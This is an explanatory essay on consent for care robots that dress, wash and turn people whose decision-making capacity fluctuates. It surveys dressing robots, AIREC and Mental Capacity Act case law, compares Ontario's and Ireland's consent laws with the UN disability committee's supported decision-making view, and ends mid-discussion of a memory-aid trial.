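# How care robots should handle consent from users whose capacity fluctuates

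## Intimate care by robots, and what it means for capacity to fluctuate

A care robot physically helps a person with daily living. The help discussed here involves touching the body, such as lifting an arm, pulling up a sleeve, wiping skin or rolling someone over in bed. Some of it is intimate, because dressing, washing and toileting expose or touch private parts of the body. A human carer who does these tasks well asks first and watches for the answer, which requires that the person be able to decide. Many people who need such help have dementia or another illness in which the ability to decide comes and goes. A woman who could agree to a wash at nine may be unable to agree to it, or to refuse it, at half past nine. What should then authorise a robot to keep touching her is a question for law and ethics as much as for engineering. It has become a practical question only recently, as engineers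 have come close to building such robots.

### What the machines can do

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) separates socially assistive robots, which help through company, conversation and prompting, from assistive robots, which help people with physical disabilities to eat, move about and keep clean. A mistake about consent is far more serious when the robot touches people. Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire with a brain injury and dementia, shares his flat with Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that a university laboratory is testing there. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), it rolls out several times a day to remind him to eat or drink, and it asks him a yes-or-no question about whether he wants to exercise. If it mishears his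 answer, he gets an exercise video he did not want, whereas a dressing robot that misheard him with its gripper halfway up his sleeve would be handling his body against his wishes.

Most of the equipment in daily use either talks or only senses, and the sources cited here do not show robots undressing anyone. In Japan, 66.7% of residential care facilities use a bed sensor every day and 9.1% use a transfer aid, although transfer aids attract better subsidies, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). At one Tokyo facility, a doll-sized robot sang pop songs and led residents in stretching while human staff did other work, as Reuters reported in The Star's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025). Humanoids are arriving too, mostly to help staff. The start-up donut robotics and the care-home operator Charm Care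 have been experimenting together since July 2026, according to the start-up's press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) links care robots in nursing homes to better staff retention and higher employment.

Dressing robots exist in laboratories. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) tested a robot that pulled sleeves up the arms of 12 people aged 21 to 39, in 22 trials each. The participants copied arm movements from a video in most trials and improvised in some. They could end a trial by asking, and most people in the earlier data-collection sessions had complained of tired arms. *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) adds a second robot arm because one often fails with tight clothes. It assumes that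 the wearer's arm keeps still, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for elderly people. The two-armed robot in *Wearing A Coat* (2026) puts on both sleeves of a coat and copes when the wearer shifts stance between sleeves, but in that test the wearer deliberately held out an arm to meet the sleeve.

Washing is further behind. Early bed-bathing robots wiped a single stretch of arm with a soft tool and often needed a human to move the limb before they could reach the rest. *Manip4Care* (2025) addresses this by having the robot reposition limbs itself. For *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026), Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues recorded three clinicians wearing pressure-sensing gloves as they washed six able-bodied adults, aged 22 to 31, who sat on a stool with most of their limbs bare. The researchers then used the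 recordings to drive a soft robotic hand, which washed a mannequin. The data set is the most detailed record yet of how carers wash people, but it leaves out the chest and pelvis, where consent matters most, because the ethics board's restrictions ruled those recordings out. That was surely the right call for a first study.

The prototype closest to nappy changing is AIREC, a 150 kg humanoid that a team at Waseda University in Tokyo is developing with government money. In February 2025 it rolled a researcher from his back onto his side, which is how carers begin a nappy change. Shigeki Sugano, who then led the project, told Reuters that he did not expect it to be ready for care facilities until around 2030. *一人に一台一生寄り添うスマートロボット*, Sugano's final report on the project, also lists putting on socks, sitting a person up and wiping the body among the things AIREC has done. For the turning manoeuvre,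 the team drew on how older people are moved in a working care home, but it tested the robot itself on mannequins and healthy adults.

*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the robot AIREC lifted a 15 kg medical mannequin out of bed and set it down in a wheelchair with no human help. AIREC was replaying a movement it had learned in simulation and could not adjust along the way, and the same replay sometimes failed. To hold a 50 kg person, each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of torque, but AIREC's are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, but the researchers regard safety as the deeper obstacle, because a typical neural network cannot guarantee that a small change in the situation won't lead to a dangerous movement. In simulation, a comparison version without the researchers' guidance mostly threw the human model when the chair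 was far away, and in one run carried it upside down by the ankles.

Nappy changing is still an aim for AIREC, whose researchers told NVIDIA, the chipmaker, that it was one of the abilities they were working on. *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives 2030 as the target for the project's new phase. JST, the funder, describes the work more vaguely on its *Moonshot Goal 3* programme page, as physical support tasks that involve interaction with people. The Phoenix article also describes a Shenzhen company's humanoids for helping disabled older people to toilet, bathe and dress, and reports that similar products are on trial in Chinese care homes. It does not report how many residents these robots touch or for which tasks, and this is where the evidence is thinnest and most likely to change soon.

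### Agreeing, refusing and going along

Consent is permission for a specific act, given voluntarily by an informed person who is able to decide about it. If a man knows that the robot is about to lift his elbow and pull a shirt sleeve up his arm, and he tells it to go ahead, he has consented to that but not to a change of underwear.

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it must be made. *Healthcare decision-making capacity in old age* (Amaral, Simões and colleagues, 2022) uses a common account that divides capacity into the abilities to understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to oneself, reason about the options, and communicate a choice. For example, a woman has the capacity to decide whether a robot should help her dress if she can understand that it will take off her nightdress, appreciate that this means the one she is wearing, weigh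 this against waiting for a human carer, and communicate her choice. The account is based on American legal standards for medical consent. Portuguese law, the paper's focus, requires a patient to have the necessary discernment but does not specify which abilities that takes.

Because capacity is tied to a particular decision at a particular time, a diagnosis does not settle whether someone has it. Amaral and colleagues stress that a person with mild cognitive impairment or dementia may well have capacity. A person can also have capacity for one decision but not another, so someone who could not weigh up the sale of a house may be perfectly able to decide whether to wear a cardigan.

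People without capacity can still express assent or dissent, or they may simply acquiesce. Assent is affirmative agreement, in words or conduct, from someone who may lack capacity. For example, a woman being dressed by a robot may be unable to say what the robot is, but she assents if she pushes her hand down the sleeve when the cuff touches her fingers. Dissent is an objection from such a person, also in words or conduct, as when she says "no" or pulls her arm in against her chest. Acquiescence is going along with something without agreeing to it, as when her arm hangs loose and she looks at the wall while the robot puts the sleeve on.

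Acquiescence is especially hard for a robot to interpret. A sleeve can slide on without resistance whether the person is willing to be dressed or their arm is merely loose, and a robot that takes a lack of resistance for agreement will treat both cases the same way. Laboratory trials do little to expose this problem because their participants have volunteered and know how to stop the robot.

Consent to touch matters legally as well as morally. In England and other common-law countries, intentionally touching someone without consent or another lawful justification is battery, even if the touch is painless, leaves no mark and is well meant. A gentle, competent wash can therefore be battery if the person had capacity and refused it.

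When a person lacks capacity, the law needs a basis for care other than consent, or nobody could lawfully change them out of wet clothes. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects a carer who has taken reasonable steps to find out whether the person has capacity, and who reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests. Judging best interests includes considering the person's own wishes and values. These provisions were written with human carers in mind. A robot is not a legal person, so a claim would have to be brought against whoever built, supplied or deployed it, and it is far from clear what would replace the carer's reasonable belief when no carer was in the room.

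AIREC's developers reached a related conclusion through safety engineering. Sugano describes the usual procedure as assessing the remaining risks in advance and obtaining the user's agreement to them before the machine is cleared for use. The project's risk specialists concluded that this would be inadequate for AIREC, partly because its users' physical and cognitive abilities may decline. Risk would have to be assessed in real time, with agreement formed as the help went along. They also found that in some care tasks the robot could not both carry out the movement and assess the person's state, so they recommended a separate system for the assessment. AIREC can talk while it helps someone sit up, and two raters judged most of its replies suitable for the stage of the movement, but giving a suitable reply is not the same as obtaining the person's agreement.

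### How capacity comes and goes

Capacity fluctuates when a person can make the same decision at some times and not at others. The times when they can make it are called lucid periods. The cause strongly affects how long these periods last and whether anyone can tell when one is about to end.

Lewy body dementia, in which clumps of protein build up inside nerve cells, is the clearest example of fluctuating capacity. Marked swings in attention and alertness are one of the core features doctors use to diagnose it, and a swing can take minutes or hours, sometimes days. Recurrent visual hallucinations are another core feature, and could affect how a person perceives a robotic arm approaching the bed. Dressing a frail person can take a quarter of an hour, so the person could have capacity when the robot starts and lose it before the robot finishes.

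Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness, often caused by an infection, an operation or a new drug. It develops over hours or a few days and typically fluctuates over the course of a day. It then clears over days or weeks once the cause has been dealt with, though not always completely. People with dementia are especially prone to it. A resident whose capacity has been steady for a year can lose it because of a bladder infection, and a robot that relies on last week's assessment will wrongly treat her as able to consent.

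In Parkinson's disease, capacity often fluctuates with the timing of medication. The main drug, levodopa, wears off some hours after each dose, and the "off" periods that follow can bring anxiety, low mood and slowed thinking along with stiffness. This is the most predictable of the patterns, and a carer can often plan around it. It is also easy to misread, because someone who is stiff, slow and barely audible may have full capacity and only need more time to say "no".

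Some people with Alzheimer's disease become more confused and agitated from the late afternoon on, a pattern clinicians call sundowning. This is around the time carers help people undress for bed, so consent to the morning routine is a poor guide to consent in the evening.

Capacity changes much more slowly in bipolar disorder. An episode of mania or depression usually lasts weeks, and a person may lack capacity for some decisions during much of it and regain it afterwards. Most people with the disorder need no help with dressing, so it matters here mainly for those who also have a physical disability. For them, a capacity check done in the morning will usually still be valid in the afternoon, which nobody can assume with Lewy body dementia.

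There seems to be no good estimate of how many people can decide about being dressed at eight o'clock but not at ten, although figures for the underlying illnesses are fairly good. About 55 million people have dementia, Amaral and colleagues report, with 139 million projected for 2050, and Alzheimer's disease accounts for 60 to 70% of cases. Lewy body dementia is much rarer, at roughly one dementia diagnosis in 25 in the community and somewhat more in specialist clinics, though doctors probably miss many cases. Delirium affects about a fifth to a quarter of patients on general medical wards. Published estimates for sundowning range from a few per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease to more than half, which is too wide a range to plan with.

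### A woman of 78

In an invented case, a robot arm dresses a 78-year-old woman with Lewy body dementia each morning. She agreed to this while lucid, when she understood what the arm would do and could decide about it. On some mornings she does not recognise the robot.

Robots cannot yet do what this case describes. The arms that now pull sleeves onto volunteers in their twenties and thirties are a long way from dressing her without human help. Even on a morning when she has no idea what the arm is, she may have the capacity to decide whether anything should touch her. It is also unclear how much her earlier agreement covered. She may have meant it for the mornings when she would be confused, or she may never have imagined being frightened of the robot. Leaving her alone is also bad for her if she is cold or her nightclothes are wet.

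There are five main views about what should authorise the robot to continue. On the capacity-test view, someone must establish whether she can make this decision this morning, and her yes or no is binding if she can. Advocates of supported decision-making reply that she should have whatever help she needs to reach and express her own decision, and that nobody should decide for her. Others would go by her present assent and dissent, whatever her capacity, so the robot continues if she holds out her arm and stops if she pulls it away. Defenders of advance instructions would follow the instructions she gave, while lucid, for her care at times when she cannot decide. Others hold that none of this can safely be left to a machine, so a person must see her and make the judgement whenever her capacity is in doubt.

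## The view that capacity must be tested for each decision

The argument for a capacity test is that without one, the law would have to treat all refusals alike. Two residents of a care home might both say no to a wash. One is a retired postman who dislikes being washed before breakfast and understands that he will smell until noon. The other has delirium, is lying in a wet bed and believes the carer has come to drown her. If every refusal were final, carers would have to leave her there until her skin broke down. But if carers could override any refusal, they would be allowed to strip and wash the postman whenever they thought it would do him good. A capacity test lets the law treat the two refusals differently, because he can make this decision and she, for the moment, cannot.

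The test also protects people who agree to something they lack the capacity to decide. A confused resident who nods at everything would nod at a stranger who wanted to undress her, and a rule that covered only refusals would not protect her. Under capacity law, her nod is not consent to being undressed, so whoever undresses her must rely on her best interests instead. However, the UK Supreme Court held in 2026 that people without capacity can consent to care arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty (39 Essex Chambers, *Mental Capacity Report*, 2026).

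A person who fails the test should also lose very little. A woman who cannot decide about her nightdress at eight o'clock loses control of only that decision, and only until she can make it again.

### Getting dressed under the Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the test for capacity comes from the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies to dressing. Sefton Council's guide for care providers, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, lists washing, dressing and hair-brushing among the everyday things that need a person's permission.

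Section 1 sets out five principles. A carer must assume that the 78-year-old woman has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Before treating her as unable to decide, he must take all practicable steps to help her, such as finding her hearing aid. He cannot treat her as incapable merely because her choice seems unwise, such as wearing a sundress in January. If she does lack capacity, he must act in her best interests, and he must first consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. A blanket round her shoulders will often keep her as warm as a cardigan, without anyone bending her arm.

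*Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen, 2025) quotes a judge's warning that nobody may use the presumption of capacity to avoid assessing a person whose capacity is in legitimate doubt. That rules out the simplest design for a robot, which would assume that every user has capacity and take every "yes" as consent.

Under sections 2 and 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if she cannot make the decision at the material time because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. She cannot make it if she is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. An assessor should first ask whether she can make the decision, and only then whether an impairment is the cause. The official 2007 Code of Practice reverses these steps, an error the Supreme Court corrected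 in 2021. A robot designed to follow the Code would start from the diagnosis, so on a dementia ward it would be inclined to find that every patient lacked capacity.

To decide whether to wear a cardigan, she must understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. For an ordinary cardigan, she needs to understand little more than that it will keep her warmer. In decisions about care, the relevant information usually also includes who would provide the support, according to *Mental Capacity for Care Providers* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues, 2026). This suggests she should know that a machine will be helping her. If she thinks the robot's arm is her late husband's and holds out her hand to it, she may understand that the cardigan will warm her but have agreed to his touch rather than the robot's.

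A high bar could also take away decisions that people make easily with a human carer. Many people who can choose between two cardigans could not explain what a robot is, and if capacity depended on that, they would lose the choice when a robot dressed them. Case law requires a person to understand the salient factors, not every detail, so a sensible reading might be that the user needs to know that a machine is about to move her arm and that she can stop it. No court seems to have decided the point.

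The Act sets no minimum time for retaining information, and someone who can hold it only briefly may still have capacity. *Maximising inclusivity in care home research* (Campbell-Smith, Rees and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of air filters in 91 English care homes where staff struggled to judge whether residents could retain what they heard about the study. A robot helping someone dress can repeat the explanation at each garment, so perhaps the person need only remember it from one garment to the next, rather than until they are fully dressed.

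To use or weigh the information, she must be able to weigh the chill against her dislike of being handled, though her decision need not be wise. She can then communicate it by any means, including a squeeze of the hand. Ruck Keene and colleagues note that courts have also treated people who cannot express a stable preference as failing this last requirement. A robot could easily misapply that. If a woman agrees to the cardigan, refuses when it reaches her elbow and then agrees again, she may be unable to settle on an answer, or she may have refused because the wool was scratchy.

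If she fails the test, section 4 governs what is in her best interests. The carer must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity and, if so, when. Waiting is often right for a decision about a cardigan, and *Common obstacles, challenges and barriers*, from the NHS trust Mersey Care, repeats the Code's suggestion of putting a decision off until the person can make it. This works well for someone with Parkinson's disease whose tablet will take effect in forty minutes, but badly for someone with Lewy body dementia in a wet nightdress, whose next lucid period might come at a quarter past nine or tomorrow.

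Section 4 also requires the carer to involve her as far as he reasonably can, to consider her past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and to consult people such as her family where practicable. Carers won't call her daughter every morning about a cardigan, so much of this happens when the home writes the care plan. A robot working from the plan would have a record of her past wishes but would still have to find out what she wants today.

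Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes most of this care lawful. According to the government's explanatory notes, it puts a carer in the position he would have been in if the woman he cares for had had capacity and consented. It is a defence to battery but not to negligence, so it does not protect him if he carelessly breaks her wrist, and extra conditions apply if he restrains her. He must take reasonable steps to establish whether she lacks capacity before he acts, and must still reasonably believe that she lacks it while he is acting. If her capacity fluctuates and she becomes lucid while he is dressing her and tells him to stop, his belief may no longer be reasonable, even if it was when he began.

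### What courts do when capacity fluctuates

The Act has no special rule for people whose capacity fluctuates, so judges have had to develop one, mostly in disputes about where people live and how they manage an illness.

CDM, the subject of two of the main judgments, was a woman in her sixties with a personality disorder and diabetes so badly controlled that she had lost part of a leg. In 2018 Mr Justice Cohen held that her capacity to manage the diabetes fluctuated. In his view, she had capacity when her decisions were appropriate, but "when making manifestly inappropriate decisions she lacks capacity" (quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity: micro vs macro decisions*). This leaves almost no right to make unwise decisions. A robot that followed the rule would always accept a user's agreement to wear a cardigan, but would treat a sufficiently awkward refusal as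 a sign that the user lacked capacity.

Cohen was more cautious about CDM's capacity to manage her personal care. She looked after herself in the care home with some encouragement, and he was not satisfied that she lacked this capacity, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM*. Her trouble with insulin did not determine whether she could make decisions about washing.

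Events before the case returned to court in 2019 showed how badly separate tests could go. In October 2018 an ambulance crew judged CDM capable of refusing hospital and left her at the care home. By the next day she had been vomiting for two days, could not sit up and was barely responsive. Alison Beck, a psychologist, told the court that managing diabetes is one continuous decision, because whether to eat a carrot depends on what you have already eaten and will eat later. Beck could not tell staff how to recognise when CDM had lost capacity, because CDM could be overwhelmed by emotion without showing it.

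In *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM*, Newton (2019) accepted her evidence. He ruled that managing the diabetes was a single "macro-decision" which CDM lacked capacity to make, so the issue of fluctuation did not arise. He acknowledged that CDM might sometimes be capable of making the smaller decisions within it. Her lawyers had objected that this approach would treat people as lacking capacity they had, and Newton did not really answer that objection. He also noticed that a senior nurse's evidence about CDM's capacity to decide on blood tests was really about whether CDM complied with them. It would be easy to make the same mistake with a user who lets a robot dress her, by treating her compliance as evidence of capacity.

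Sir Mark Hedley took a similar line a few months later in *Cheshire West and Chester Council v PWK*, which concerned a young man who might seem capable when relaxed but often lacked capacity when anxious. Hedley distinguished isolated decisions, such as making a will, from those that come up regularly and sometimes at short notice, such as managing one's affairs. An isolated decision calls for a judgement about the person's capacity at that moment. For repeated decisions he took a longer view, starting from incapacity and relying on the best-interests duties in section 4 to protect the person. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity: another judicial take* quotes his qualification that the closer someone is to capacity at the moment of decision, the more weight their views must carry.

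Since then, judges have not all taken the longer view. Mrs Justice Lieven preferred it in a 2023 case because the alternative, an advance declaration covering the times when the woman would lack capacity, would have been unworkable for her carers. In 2024 Mrs Justice Theis dealt with a woman who lost capacity when she dissociated (became cut off from her surroundings). Theis confirmed that the court could make such a declaration but decided not to. Mills & Reeve's *An anticipatory declaration vs s.5 and s.6 of the Mental Capacity Act* (2024) reports that carers could rely on section 5, and on the rules about restraint, whenever the woman's capacity lapsed. Of these rulings, Theis's comes closest to something a dressing robot could use, because it leaves a person in charge of her own decisions between lapses.

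Dressing does not fit Hedley's distinction well, although it looks like a repeated decision because it happens every day. Newton joined CDM's decisions together because each depended on the others, whereas turning down a cardigan on Tuesday has no bearing on what the user wears on Wednesday. Washing is a little different, because missed washes become a health problem if they continue for a month.

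The longer view would also be harsh here. Suppose carers presume that the woman of 78 lacks capacity because she is confused most mornings. On a morning when she is lucid and says no, her refusal would carry weight but wouldn't be final, and a robot might undress her while she understands exactly what is happening. The main strength of the capacity-test view is that a capable person's refusal is final, and people whose capacity fluctuates would lose that protection. Treating each morning as a separate decision would preserve it, but somebody would have to judge her capacity afresh every morning. That judgement couldn't wait for a good day and a doctor's visit, as it could for a will, because she may need changing out of a wet nightdress.

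In a 2014 ruling on capacity to consent to sex, which Newton quotes, the Court of Appeal held that for recurring decisions the question is whether the person can make decisions of that kind. This helps a little, because one assessment can cover many occasions, but agreeing once still does not count as agreeing every time. Someone who has the capacity to consent to sex can still refuse on any given night, and the same ought to hold for being undressed by a robot.

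### Ontario's approach

In Canada, Ontario's Health Care Consent Act, passed in 1996, has a part on "personal assistance services", which include help with washing, dressing, grooming, eating and using the toilet. The rules mainly concern residents of long-term care homes. A resident is capable if she can understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. The test does not separately require her to retain the information, which may help people whose main difficulty is memory. Under the Act, a person may be capable for one service and not another, or at one time and not another.

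The larger difference from England is who makes the judgement. In England the carer holding the cardigan can form a belief about the resident's capacity and act on it. In Ontario an evaluator, who might be a nurse, an occupational therapist or a social worker, must find the resident incapable before a substitute decision-maker can decide for her. The substitute, often a relative, must be legally entitled to decide, and must follow any applicable wish the resident expressed while capable or otherwise act in her best interests. The resident can challenge the finding before a tribunal. Because a service can be a whole plan of care, a daughter could agree to a robot dressing her mother without considering each garment.

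This approach suits a robot because humans find the resident incapable and give permission, so the robot doesn't have to judge her capacity itself. It works much less well when capacity changes within a morning. If the resident regains capacity, her own decision prevails, but someone with Lewy body dementia might regain it twice before noon with no evaluator in the building.

### A test before every garment

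English guidance does not require a formal capacity test for each garment a person puts on. Ruck Keene and colleagues distinguish considering capacity, which good carers do all the time by watching and talking to people, from formally determining and recording it. The choice between a bath and a shower normally needs no record. A refusal of personal care that could seriously harm someone needs a formal determination, and a clothing choice that clearly endangers their health may need one. Ruck Keene and colleagues write that the courts do not "salami slice" capacity into every small thing a person might decide. They recommend a single good assessment covering the main decisions about care, and a fresh one only when there is a specific reason, beyond the passage of time, to think capacity may have changed.

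That advice is sensible for people whose capacity is fairly steady. With Lewy body dementia, there is reason every morning, and possibly every ten minutes, to think capacity may have changed. But a full test each time would be unreasonable. Changing from nightclothes into day clothes might involve seven garments, and checking all four abilities for each would mean 28 checks. By the end she would be cold and fed up with the robot, and the questions might have taken up her whole lucid period.

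Formal assessment may be easier to automate than informal assessment. *Capacity for Care Providers* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2024) quotes a 2023 judgment that sets the minimum record as a careful, concise account of the decision, the relevant information, how the assessor conveyed that information, and the result. Software could produce such a record for every decision, even for help with a single sleeve. Informal assessment depends on noticing, for example, that a user is answering more slowly than usual or has called the carer by a sister's name.

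A workable version would probably leave the main assessment to a person. The robot would check again where the decision really changes, above all just before it uncovers her, and would fetch a carer if anything seemed different from usual. This would reduce the number of checks from 28 to perhaps two or three, but it only works if someone or something can detect a lapse in her capacity.

### Whether a machine can hold a reasonable belief

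A robot cannot use section 5 as a defence, so the question is whether somebody else's belief can cover what it does. If a carer talks to the woman, concludes that she cannot decide this morning, starts the robot and stays to watch, the belief is the carer's and the robot is a tool, like a hoist. The case is harder if the carer then goes next door, because at twelve minutes past eight she may still hold the belief she formed at eight but can no longer see whether it is true.

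Suppose that no carer has checked on the woman, and the robot's software estimates a 70% chance that she lacks capacity. There is some reason to rely on that estimate. The software could log its questions and her responses, whereas a carer's belief at the end of a night shift may be little more than habit. Courts decide whether someone lacks capacity on the balance of probabilities, and 70% would meet that standard if the estimate were sound.

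But section 5 also requires reasonable steps to establish whether she has capacity, and those open-ended steps include finding out why she isn't answering. Her hearing aid may be in the drawer, or the robot may have hurt her shoulder yesterday. An estimate based only on what the robot records could miss both. If the estimate relied heavily on her age or diagnosis, it would also conflict with section 2, under which nobody can establish a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, or from a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about her.

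Mental Capacity Law and Policy observes that, outside court, professionals have "only" to explain why, at any given point, they reasonably believed that the person had or lacked capacity. A manufacturer could explain why its robots are usually right about people with Lewy body dementia, but section 5 requires a belief about this woman's capacity this morning, while her arm is in the sleeve.

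## The view that the person should be supported to decide, never replaced

Some disability-rights lawyers think nobody should have to judge this woman's capacity at all. In their view, she keeps the legal right to decide about her own body every morning, whether she is confused or lucid, and she exercises it through supported decision-making. The legal basis for this view is Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a treaty that the UN adopted in 2006 and most countries have ratified.

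### A right that does not come and go

The fullest statement of the view is *General comment No. 1 (2014)* by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the experts who monitor the treaty. The Committee separates legal capacity and mental capacity, which English law joins together. Legal capacity is the ability to hold and exercise rights. Mental capacity is skill at making decisions, which differs between people and can differ in one person depending on her surroundings. The Committee reads Article 12 to mean that a lack of mental capacity, real or supposed, never justifies taking away a person's legal capacity.

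The Committee objects that assessors apply tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act in a discriminatory way to disabled people. For example, a healthy man of forty can go a week without washing and nobody will ask whether he has weighed the consequences, while a care-home resident who does the same may be assessed. The Committee also objects that the tests depend on an outsider accurately assessing the inner workings of someone's mind. This objection seems even stronger when the outsider is a robot relying on a camera and a 70% estimate of the person's capacity.

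The approach also has a practical appeal for someone with Lewy body dementia. Under a capacity test, her "no" is final at 8:00 but may be only one consideration at 8:12, so a robot has to detect when her legal position changes. If she never loses the right to decide, the robot only has to judge how much help she needs at the time, and if it misjudges, it will explain the cardigan too often or not often enough. The Committee accepts that the robot still needs some way to make this judgment, and calls for new indicators of support needs that do not depend on assessing mental capacity.

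When nobody can work out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the Committee would have carers act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences", meaning their best reading of what she wants and values, instead of her best interests. English law already makes carers consider her wishes and values, so the two standards will often lead to the same decision. They differ for a woman who wore one gardening jumper for weeks at a time all her life and now cannot say what she would like. A carer thinking of her best interests might well put her in something clean, whereas one interpreting her will would probably choose the jumper.

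The view is hardest to accept when the delirious woman in the wet bed refuses to be changed. The Committee recommends that decisions about a person's physical or mental integrity require that person's own free and informed consent, and it says safeguards must respect the right to take risks and make mistakes. Read strictly, this means nobody could authorise changing her while she says no. But the Committee also says support must protect freedom from ill-treatment, and leaving her there for long enough would be ill-treatment. The general comment does not explain how to choose between respecting her refusal and protecting her from ill-treatment.

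Agreement also causes problems. If a resident nods at everything, advocates of support would say that her nod is weak evidence of what she wants, so a supporter should look for better evidence. That is sensible, but someone must still judge whether she has really made a decision, which is somewhat similar to what a capacity assessor does.

### Three tiers of help in Ireland

General comments don't bind courts, and few governments have gone as far as the Committee wants, though Ireland has gone further than most. Most of its *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (as published by the Law Reform Commission) took effect in April 2023. The Act provides for the repeal of an 1871 lunacy law.

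The Act keeps a capacity test much like England's, but does not require an impairment of the mind or brain. A person meets the test's requirement of understanding if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, with visual aids if they help. Alongside the test, the Act provides three levels of help.

At the lightest level of support, the woman of 78 appoints a decision-making assistant. If she chose her daughter, the daughter could explain what the robot is going to do, find out what her mother wants, help her express it, and try to make sure it happens. The daughter could not decide for her mother, and any resulting decision would legally be her mother's own.

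A co-decision-maker, who must be a relative or friend she trusts, has more responsibility. They make specified decisions jointly with her, but must go along with her wishes unless it is reasonably foreseeable that serious harm to someone will result. A daughter in this role could tell her mother that the sundress was a poor choice for January, but she would normally have to accept it. The agreement takes effect only once the Director of the Decision Support Service, a public official, has registered it. The application must include a professional's statement that the woman can make those decisions with the co-decision-maker's help.

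Ireland still allows substitution at the highest level of intervention. If a court finds that a person cannot make a decision even with a co-decision-maker, or that she needs one and has nobody suitable, it can appoint a representative to decide for her. It can also make the decision itself, for example when the matter is urgent. The representative must try to learn her will and preferences, and the Act's general principles require anyone intervening to give effect to them, past and present, as far as practicable. But the same principles require the intervener to act for her benefit, so the idea behind best interests remains. The Committee would not accept this arrangement, since it holds that developing support while keeping substitution fails to comply with Article 12.

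The tiers suit people whose abilities decline slowly. A co-decision-maker who believes that the woman can no longer make the decisions even with help, or that she can now make them alone, must promptly inform the Director. With Lewy body dementia, that could mean two notices in one morning. An assistant has no such duty, so the lightest tier is the most practical for her, but it helps least on mornings when she cannot decide at all. The Act also lacks a general defence for carers like section 5 in England. When nobody has legal authority to decide for her, a carer who gets her out of wet clothes on such a morning probably has to rely on the older common-law doctrine of necessity.

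### What support would look like at the bedside

A dressing robot could provide much of this support, starting with choosing a good time to ask. Care homes tend to dress people when the staff rota allows, but a robot not tied to the rota could offer help when the woman is usually at her clearest. Under the Irish principles, anyone intervening must consider how likely the person is to regain capacity and how urgent the matter is. Some care cannot wait, so the robot should also ask her during a clear period how she would like it to act when she is less able to decide.

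The robot could then hold up the cardigan to show her what it means. Seeing the cardigan helps her understand more than hearing the word does, especially if she has lost some of her vocabulary. To make clear that a machine will be moving her arm, the robot might first let her touch the gripper, or draw the sleeve over her hand and off again.

Hirakawa, Aita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 Japanese professionals with experience of dementia care for *Factors in Patient-Clinician Interactions That Influence the Decision-Making Process of Older Patients*. Some said that older patients are often left out of decisions even about daily matters, which the researchers take to include what to wear. One social worker they interviewed thought yes-or-no questions were a poor way to find out whether someone can decide. A robot could instead hold up a blue cardigan and a green one, which may work better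 because the person can answer by reaching. But this assumes the person wants a cardigan, so the robot has to offer "neither" and "not yet" just as plainly. The researchers interviewed no patients, so the study doesn't show whether people with dementia find such choices helpful.

Supporting her also means understanding her own words and signs. The Committee says that a person's way of communicating must not be a barrier to support, even if very few people understand it. She might say "lovely" when she wants people to go away. Her daughter would know this, but a new carer, or a speech recogniser trained on other people, would take it for a yes. *Dementia, cognitive impairment and capacity*, guidance from the Australian aged-care research body ARIIA, recommends learning each person's signs and regularly assigning them the same member of staff. A robot could help by keeping a list of her signs,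 compiled with her and her family, and using it every morning, even if the carer who knows what "lovely" means has left.

She might also want her daughter involved. Most daughters can't be there at eight every morning, but hers could record the explanation or join by call when asked. A live camera in a bedroom where someone is undressing is a serious intrusion, so the call should probably be audio only unless she has asked for video. Some women would rather be seen undressed by a robot than by their children, and the Committee gives people the right to refuse support or end it at any time, so she must also be able to do this with her daughter's help.

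### Whether support works

Much of the research on supporting people with dementia concerns consent to medical treatment or to taking part in studies. Rubright, Sankar and colleagues reported the best-known trial in *A memory and organizational aid improves Alzheimer disease research consent capacity* (2010). They aimed to recruit 80 patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, and asked them to consider joining an imaginary trial of an early-stage drug. An interviewer took every patient through the usual consent process, and a random draw decided which patients also received a memory aid summarising the main points in language a twelve-year-old could read.

 

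Three psychiatrists then read each interview without seeing the patient's other data, and a patient counted as capable if at least two of them thought so.

Patients who had the aid were more likely to pass and scored higher on understanding, but they did no better at appreciating how the information applied to them or at reasoning about it. Similar help with dressing would let the woman understand that the robot takes off nightdresses without helping her realize that it is about to take off hers. However, a cardigan involves far less information than a drug trial, and understanding may be a larger share of the difficulty with dressing.

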